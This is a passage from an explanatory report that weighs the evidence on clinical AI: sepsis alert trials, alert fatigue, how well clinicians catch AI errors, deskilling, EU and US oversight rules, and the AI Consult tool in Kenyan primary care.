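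MetroHealth's trial provides the best randomised evidence that a machine learning alert can get antibiotics to patients sooner. It covered 598 patients with sepsis in 2019 and used a model from Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, software hid the alerts in the control group but still recorded their times. Patients received antibiotics 42 minutes sooner when clinicians could see the alerts. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5), although Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that neither hospital mortality nor length of stay differed significantly.

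PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* reports that each alert also went to an emergency department pharmacist, who read the chart, talked to the treating clinician and, if sepsis seemed likely, sped up the antibiotics. So the trial tested the model and the pharmacist together, much as the Houston stroke trial tested alerts and messaging together. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes a retrospective study at another hospital that used Epic's model in the same year, which found no effect on time to antibiotics. The pharmacist may well explain the difference, but a randomised trial and a retrospective study could also disagree for other reasons.

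The Thai trial comes closest to showing what machine learning adds, because its control group had a rule-based alert. The median time to antibiotics fell only slightly, from 50 minutes to 46. A one-hour cut-off can make such a change look bigger, since a patient treated at 58 minutes instead of 62 counts as a success. In the trial by Scott and colleagues, alerts from two machine learning models changed neither early treatment nor the time to antibiotics.

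Non-randomised studies report more favourable results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 22 studies, only one of them randomised, linked alerts to lower mortality and faster treatment. But it also found signs of substantial publication bias in the results for time to antibiotics, which suggests that small studies with less favourable times tended to go unpublished.

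### SCREEN: the same death rate, or 15% lower?

The largest trial, SCREEN, used the simplest alert, which notified staff when two of three signs (breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state) were abnormal within 12 hours. Wards at five hospitals switched from silent to visible alerts in a random order between 2019 and 2021, and the analysis covered 60,055 patients.

Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those without. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The two results differ because wards gained the alerts over time, during the pandemic. COVID-19 was the diagnosis on admission for 11.8% of patients in the alert group and 5.2% in the other, so the alerts could have reduced deaths even though the unadjusted rates were similar. But the estimated reduction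 depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from everything else that changed in those two years.

Some of the other results make the mortality benefit harder to believe. Applying the adjusted estimates to the rates without alerts gives these approximate changes:

| Outcome | Change per 10,000 ward patients |
|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital by day 90 | 49 fewer |
| Emergency calls for cardiac arrest and similar crises | 15 more |
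| Patients starting dialysis or similar treatment | 69 more |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infections | 14 more |

*C. difficile* causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics, so an increase makes sense if alerts lead to more prescribing. The rise in dialysis is harder to explain. Some of the 49 patients whom the alerts saved may have lived long enough to need it, but even if all of them did, 20 cases would remain unexplained. Either the alerts led to some harmful treatment or the adjustment did not fully remove the effects of the pandemic, in which case the mortality estimate may also be inaccurate.

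SCREEN still provides stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison that sepsis alerts might save lives, because it counted every patient on a ward, whether or not anyone responded to an alert. It is also evidence that alerts can change care without machine learning. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.4% of patients with visible alerts received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of those whose alerts were silent.

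### Alert fatigue

Alerts help only if clinicians keep responding to them, and Epic's first sepsis model became the standard example of alerts that clinicians might start to ignore. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. It raised an alert in 18% of them, according to Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

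A correct alert doesn't help if the doctor already knows the patient has sepsis. The model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7% of septic patients. A rough calculation from these figures gives one useful alert for about every 40 patients flagged. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These percentages probably measure how well the model ranked patients, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing. Epic has since revised the model.

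According to the same article, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, while clinicians using TREWS evaluated 89%. The article attributes the higher rate to nurses and doctors helping to design TREWS, which is plausible, but the two figures come from different hospitals and may count different things. Accuracy probably explains only part of the gap. In the FDA test, about 19% of the hospital stays that the newer device flagged involved sepsis at the right time, which is better than 12% but still low.

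Clinicians may also respond to an alert too late. They evaluated only 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour and 73% within three. They were less likely to respond in time when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This is fairly direct evidence of alert fatigue, even with a tool that staff seemed to like.

The number of alerts each person receives may matter as much as the share that are correct. About 80% of COMPOSER's alerts were false, but each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month. Hospitals can also route alerts through one person before they reach the ward, such as the pharmacist at MetroHealth or a remote nurse at the 19 US hospitals. This spares other staff from handling every alert, but someone has to pay for that person's time.

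The most recent evidence from England is a 2026 study of four NHS trusts by Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*. Mortality among patients with serious infections fell in all four trusts after they introduced digital alerts, but the fall was statistically significant in only one once the researchers accounted for existing trends and changes in the kinds of patients admitted.

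In interviews for the same study, staff said alerts helped more when they didn't interrupt, when no other alert systems competed for attention, and when an emergency outreach team was available at all hours. Alerts also seemed more useful to them on general wards than in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely. These impressions are untested, but they fit the trials, in which the clearest gains in speed came when an alert reached someone whose job was to act on it.

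### Earlier antibiotics for some, unnecessary ones for others

An alert that speeds up antibiotics for septic patients will also speed them up for patients who don't need them. Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that emergency departments should judge alerts partly by whether they increase overtreatment, but few studies measure this well. The TREWS team wrote that they lacked a way to assess over-prescription.

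Their figures do allow a rough estimate. About 25% of the patients whom TREWS flagged later met the researchers' definition of sepsis, compared with about 51% of those whose alerts clinicians confirmed:

| Who gets antibiotics | Patients without sepsis treated for every 100 with sepsis |
|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | about 290 |
| Only patients whose alert a clinician confirms | about 100 |

The clinician's review therefore removes about two thirds of the potentially unnecessary treatment, but clinicians also failed to confirm 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who did have sepsis. The table probably overstates the amount of unnecessary treatment, since some of the patients without sepsis had infections that needed antibiotics anyway. Others may have avoided organ damage because the alert led to early treatment, and so were not counted as sepsis cases.

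If each hour of earlier treatment lowers the odds of death by 4%, treating 100 septic patients 1.85 hours sooner would prevent about one death. For each death prevented, about 100 patients would receive possibly unnecessary antibiotics with a clinician's review, or 290 without it. Most people would probably accept 100, particularly if doctors stop the drugs quickly when tests suggest another diagnosis. Giving 290 patients these drugs is much less attractive, because antibiotics can cause kidney damage, allergic reactions and *C. difficile* infection, and they encourage resistant bacteria.

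Doctors in the paging trial stopped antibiotics within 48 hours for about a third of patients. About 69% of patients had no positive culture within a week, although clinicians had considered sepsis likely in all of them. Both figures were nearly the same with and without reminders, so the pages don't seem to have caused extra unnecessary treatment. Harmful treatment didn't increase at MetroHealth either, where patients got antibiotics faster, as Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. But a trial of 598 patients would probably miss a rise in *C. difficile* as small as the one in SCREEN.

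The balance also depends on how ill the patient is. The 2021 international sepsis guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour for patients in shock, but allow up to three hours to investigate when sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock. An alert for a patient in the second group could reasonably lead to a bedside examination and blood tests before antibiotics, but a hospital that judges its alert only by time to antibiotics would count that delay as a failure.

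## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Clinicians who reviewed TREWS's sepsis alerts screened out many false alarms but also dismissed some real cases. Review can therefore add errors as well as remove them, and it makes AI safe only if it removes many more than it adds.

To remove an error, a clinician has to get through all of these steps:

1. See the output. Staff may never open it, as with most of the Epic sepsis alerts at one health system.
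2. Recognise the error. This is hardest when checking an answer takes as much work as producing one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.
3. Have the time and authority to reject it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Allan Tucker points out that agreeing with the AI may feel less risky than having to defend an override that turns out badly.
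4. Replace it with something better. A doctor who rightly rejects "pneumonia" may still miss the clot in the lung, and correcting the AI can lead it into new mistakes later.

### Errors removed and errors added

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the clinician catches, and w the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. Then

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

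The first term is the errors that get past the clinician, and the second is the errors that the clinician introduces. Suppose the AI is wrong for 10% of patients and clinicians override 3% of its correct outputs:

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinician catches 60% of AI errors | Clinician catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that get through | 40 | 70 |
| Errors the clinician introduces | 27 | 27 |
| Final errors | 67 (6.7%) | 97 (9.7%) |

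A clinician who catches 30 of the 100 errors the AI would make alone barely helps, and one who catches fewer than 27 does more harm than good.

Wrongful overrides matter more as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong for only 2% of patients and w stayed at 3%, clinicians would introduce 29 errors per 1,000 patients, more than the 20 that the AI would make alone. Review would then add more errors than it removed, even if clinicians caught every AI error. Clinicians do reject good advice, as they did in Kenya with AI Consult.

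The formula holds only if clinicians correct every error they catch. If they replaced half of those errors with other wrong answers, catching 60% would leave the same 9.7% error rate as catching 30%. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, but a clinician who catches only a few could still be well worth having if those few would have killed someone.

### Why unaided skill is a poor guide

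Estimates of c based on how well clinicians do without AI can be too high. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

In the example above, a hospital that assumed c = 71% would expect a final error rate of 5.6%, but at c = 39% the rate would be 8.8%. When the software missed cancers, the readers also missed some that they could find when reading without it.

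The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally see. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers overall, so the cancers AI helps find can outnumber those it causes readers to miss. Even then, readers using AI may miss some women's cancers that an unaided reader would have seen.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from the AI's errors. Sánchez also reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms and told them the ratings came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and deliberately made them wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, so the results show that radiologists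 are susceptible to bad advice but don't measure how often it misleads them at work.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

Training seems an obvious remedy. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results:

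| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, physicians got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, compared with about 90% when the advice was good. According to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

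As Sánchez notes, every physician in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether training helps. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14-point gap is between results with bad advice and results with good advice, and part of it comes from losing useful help.

The AI was wrong in half the cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This could make the result look worse or better than it would in practice. Frequent errors lower the average score more, but they also give physicians more chances to become suspicious. A doctor who sees one wrong recommendation a month has much less reason to check the next recommendation.

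### Is the problem automation, or just bad advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source misleads. If so, the trial shows only that bad advice harms diagnosis, not that physicians trust machines too much. Showing that would have required a third group that received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook.

Gaube and colleagues made roughly that comparison in an earlier experiment. According to Sánchez, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI. The objection therefore seems right about the cause, and "automation bias" may be a misleading name for much of what these studies measure.

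But the objection doesn't show that clinicians make AI safe. That depends on how many of the AI's errors they catch, regardless of why they miss the rest. A faulty model can also give the same wrong advice at hundreds of hospitals, whereas a mistaken colleague usually misleads only the people nearby.

The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If people are bad at checking any confident advice, teaching them to distrust AI in particular probably won't help much, and could make them reject more of its correct answers. Showing them which answers need checking would be better.

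### Confidence signals from other models

The same research group tested this idea in a second trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the trial's design was familiar, but now everyone faced the errors, and one group also got two kinds of signal:

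- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right.
- An accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families.

Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, scores on those were about 15 points higher. That is a useful improvement from signals that software can add automatically, although the interval is also consistent with a very small one.

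The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. The researchers, not ChatGPT, made these errors, so other LLMs had a good chance of disagreeing. When ChatGPT gets a real case wrong, perhaps because the notes leave out a crucial symptom, the other three models could easily make the same mistake. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong answer, which might be worse than seeing no light.

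The trial tested both signals together, so it is unclear whether physicians needed the benchmark figure. If physicians catch an error because three other models flagged it, much of the safety comes from those models. The traffic light doesn't supply the right answer, though, so the physician still has to find it.

### Do explanations help clinicians spot errors?

An explanation might let the clinician find the flaw in the AI's reasoning, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities with photographs of skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the condition.

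| Change in accuracy with AI | AI's answer only | With an LLM's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Public, AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Public, AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Physicians, all cases | +25.8 points | +17.7 points |

Explanations made the public follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images, the explanations still raised the public's average accuracy, so averages alone would have hidden the harm. The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which describes the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

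Wrong AI answers barely changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the physicians resilient. That may be partly true, since medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more. But physicians working alone ranked the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so there were very few correct answers for wrong advice to change.

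The same problem affects the study's measure of deference, which classes people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. If the AI was wrong on two images, a physician who ignored it completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would get both wrong 78% of the time and be classed as deferential. The definition therefore partly accounts for the finding that deferential physicians had lower unaided accuracy.

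The larger problem was that physicians didn't fully use the AI's good advice. The AI was correct in about 79% of cases, but physicians using it ranked the correct condition first in only about 33%. They included it among their top three in about 60% of cases, so many seem to have listed the AI's answer below their own.

Explanations did have one clear advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a dermatologist, though the experiment didn't offer that option.

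### Reasons, lists and bare answers

How the AI presents its answer can matter more than whether it gives reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Their results give rough values for e, c and w:

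| GPT-4's output | Wrong diagnoses (e) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists rejected (c) | Correct diagnoses that radiologists rejected (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 25% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 35% | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 70% | 6–9% |

(For the ranked list, the figures refer to the diagnosis at the top. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

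Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, the largest gain of the three. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists correct the AI's mistakes. The table only partly supports this, because radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw no reasoning. With reasoning, they mainly rejected fewer correct diagnoses, and GPT-4 itself made fewer errors.

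The ranked list did much worse, perhaps because five options look like a complete set and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth. But the AI got only four to seven cases wrong in each format, and not always the same ones, so the list's errors may instead have been more plausible. When the researchers included only the cases that the AI got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant benefit.

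The experiment also shows that the formula can greatly underestimate the final error rate when clinicians reject an error without fixing it. With step-by-step reasoning, the formula predicts a final error rate of 11–13%, but every group of radiologists made more errors than GPT-4 alone, which had an error rate of 20%. A rough calculation suggests that radiologists found the right diagnosis for at most about half of the wrong ones they rejected, so they often suspected an error without knowing the correct diagnosis.

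Other explanations may work better for specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI without them. The gain was small, and the task was one in which doctors can check the spot for the feature the AI describes.

### Tired doctors and unopened tools

Most of these experiments showed the AI's answer to doctors who had time to read it, but doctors in an emergency department may not open it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision support tool built from several LLMs. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool.

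Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. Doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, so they seem to have reserved it for decisions where they expected it to help.

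Use of the tool also fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Yesil blames fatigue for this as well, but doctors were no further into their shifts in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned that the tool rarely changed what they did. Patients stayed for an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

If a doctor never opens an optional tool, the patient misses its good advice but is safe from its errors, so this is not really a failure of review. Fatigue is more dangerous when the doctor has to approve an output, because a tired doctor can sign without reading. The SHAKED trial doesn't show how often this happens, and its doctors would have had few errors to catch, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. If that 1% error rate is typical, review can improve on the tool only if doctors wrongly override fewer than about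 1% of its correct outputs.

### Does unaided skill fade?

Clinicians may catch fewer of an AI's errors after relying on it for several years. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The main measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

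Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen in late 2021. After that, doctors used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports the results:

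| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not change.

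A before-and-after study can't show that the AI caused the fall, and there are several other candidates:

- Workload. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, as the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out in Science Media Centre Spain's article. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully.
- Inspection time. Doctors find more adenomas when they withdraw the camera slowly, but the study didn't report how long they took.
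- Other changes. Tucker notes that the endoscopy department went through major changes in the middle of the study.
- Different patients. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate, so it makes the fall harder to explain away, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have picked up a habit, such as waiting for a marker to appear on the screen even on days when the software was off, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

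van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots growths, doctors can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to remove. This is a reasonable trade as long as the software works, and the letter recommends regular practice with it switched off. But the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors got better at anything else, so it is no better as evidence of reallocation than of lost skill.

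The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The doctors' detection without AI did not get worse, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The centre's doctors may not be typical, and some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

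In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. They also raise the possibility that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group may have lost skill after getting used to working with it. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If the doctors without AI had detection rates 6 percentage points lower because of lost skill, that would account for three quarters of the 8-point gain. Nobody has shown that they did, and Zhou considers the idea hard to support without knowing which doctors in those trials had used AI before.

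### What EU and US rules ask of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act also requires organisations that use such AI, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Sánchez, an amendment in July 2026 delayed these duties by a year for most AI medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

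On paper, the EU requires effective review. It explicitly requires that reviewers have authority and, at least in principle, that they can recognise errors. But the Act sets no minimum for the share of errors reviewers must catch or the time they must have. Sánchez argues that a clinician can satisfy such requirements by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, given how poorly Qazi's trained physicians did.

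The FDA's January 2026 guidance only determines which decision support software is exempt from device regulation. To be exempt, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, but clinicians don't have to do so. The exemption doesn't cover software for urgent decisions or software that analyses medical images, so products that read mammograms or mark growths during a colonoscopy are subject to device regulation.

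The FDA's condition relies on clinicians being able to judge a recommendation when they can see the reasons for it. The experiments on explanations give only weak support for this. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often without reasons as with them, and a short reason beside each of five diagnoses did not stop them from following a wrong one.

Liability law gives clinicians a motive to review the AI's recommendations carefully, but Sánchez points out that a doctor could face a claim either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The NHS body that handles negligence claims in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

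Regulators or hospitals could try to check that review is effective by counting overrides, but the count can't distinguish good review from bad. Suppose that two hospitals use the same AI, which is wrong for 10% of patients:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that clinicians catch (c) | 60% | 30% |
| Correct outputs that they wrongly override (w) | 3% | 6.3% |
| Share of all outputs that they override | 8.7% | 8.7% |
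| Final error rate | 6.7% | 12.7% |

The override rates are identical, but review removes a third of the errors at Hospital A and makes care worse than the AI alone at Hospital B. To distinguish the two cases, hospitals need to know which outputs were wrong. They can learn this slowly by following up patients. A faster method is to mix known errors into the reviewer's work and reveal each one before it can affect a patient, much as airport security staff are shown images of fake weapons. Neither the EU's rules nor the FDA's guidance requires hospitals to do this.

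## Errors and patient outcomes in Kenyan primary care

Hospitals seldom find out which of an AI's outputs were wrong and what clinicians did about them. Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, is an exception. It has used the LLM tool AI Consult since 2024, and no other LLM that checks clinicians in routine care has been tested as fully. Physicians have reviewed the tool's advice and the clinician's response in more than 2,000 real visits, and a randomised trial has followed what happened to patients.

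Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year's internship. One officer may treat a feverish baby, a pregnant woman and a man with high blood pressure in the same morning, often with nobody senior to ask.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

Clinicians using the first version of the tool had to press a button to ask for its help. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of the button rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, which is a weakness in a safety check because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask for help.

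Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background. The second version works like this:

1. The clinical officer types in the electronic record as usual.
2. When the officer leaves a key field, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The prompt includes a summary of relevant guidelines.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
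4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer changes the plan or leaves it alone. Any change triggers another check.

The clinical officer has to look at a red warning but doesn't have to agree with it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until she saw a yellow box with a note about his fast heart rate and an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur that could mean a heart defect and sent him to a specialist.

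The timing of the checks took some work to get right. In early tests the software ran only when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward.

### Fewer errors in 2025

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the others, it ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have shown.

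A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The first two columns below are calculated from the study's relative reductions and its figures for the number of visits needed to avoid one error:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
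|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% of visits | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

By this standard, more than half of the treatment plans contained an error before accounting for the AI. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* suggests that the unusually high starting rates and the non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the reductions. The standard was broad, since leaving out patient advice or a follow-up plan could count against the treatment. The percentage reductions are probably more reliable than the study's estimate that the tool would prevent 29,000 treatment errors a year at Penda, because that estimate depends directly on the starting number of errors.

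The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement score was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement should have made a difference between the groups harder to detect rather than favoured one group.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, so they couldn't tell whether a clinician had never asked a question or had asked it but not written it down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. History errors, which depend most on what the clinician writes down, also fell the most. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

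OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. These interests are a good reason to want a trial run by someone else, although the random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far the interests could have affected the results.

### The work of getting clinicians to respond

In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower among clinicians who had the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda found that 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians who could see the warnings were resolving hardly more of the problems than clinicians who couldn't.

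Penda then appointed enthusiastic users at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also revised the prompts and fixed slow responses during the first month. The clinicians who ignored the most warnings got worse towards the end.

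The share of visits that began with a red warning also fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid the pop-up, although that makes the fall in treatment warnings harder to explain.

Responding to AI Consult took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without. If that 3.4-minute difference is typical, Penda's clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though they also avoided other kinds of error in that time. That could be an excellent use of time at a quiet clinic but a poor one where long queues lead sick patients to leave without being seen.

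Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran the independent test, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

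The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment could count as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Staff who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported problems.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher.

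In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, officers with AI Consult had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, though visits with the tool tended to be slightly longer. In the 2025 study, visits with the tool had been 3.4 minutes longer, and neither study found that AI Consult saves time. The difference may have shrunk because officers became quicker at handling the warnings, or because they responded to them less, since the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The two studies may also have timed visits differently.

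### How 2.2% can be better than 2.0%

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, yet the adjusted odds were 23% lower. This can happen when the groups attend different clinics. In this invented example, AI Consult reduces failures at both clinics, but most of the patients who get it attend the clinic where failure is more common:

| Patients with treatment failure | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
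|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
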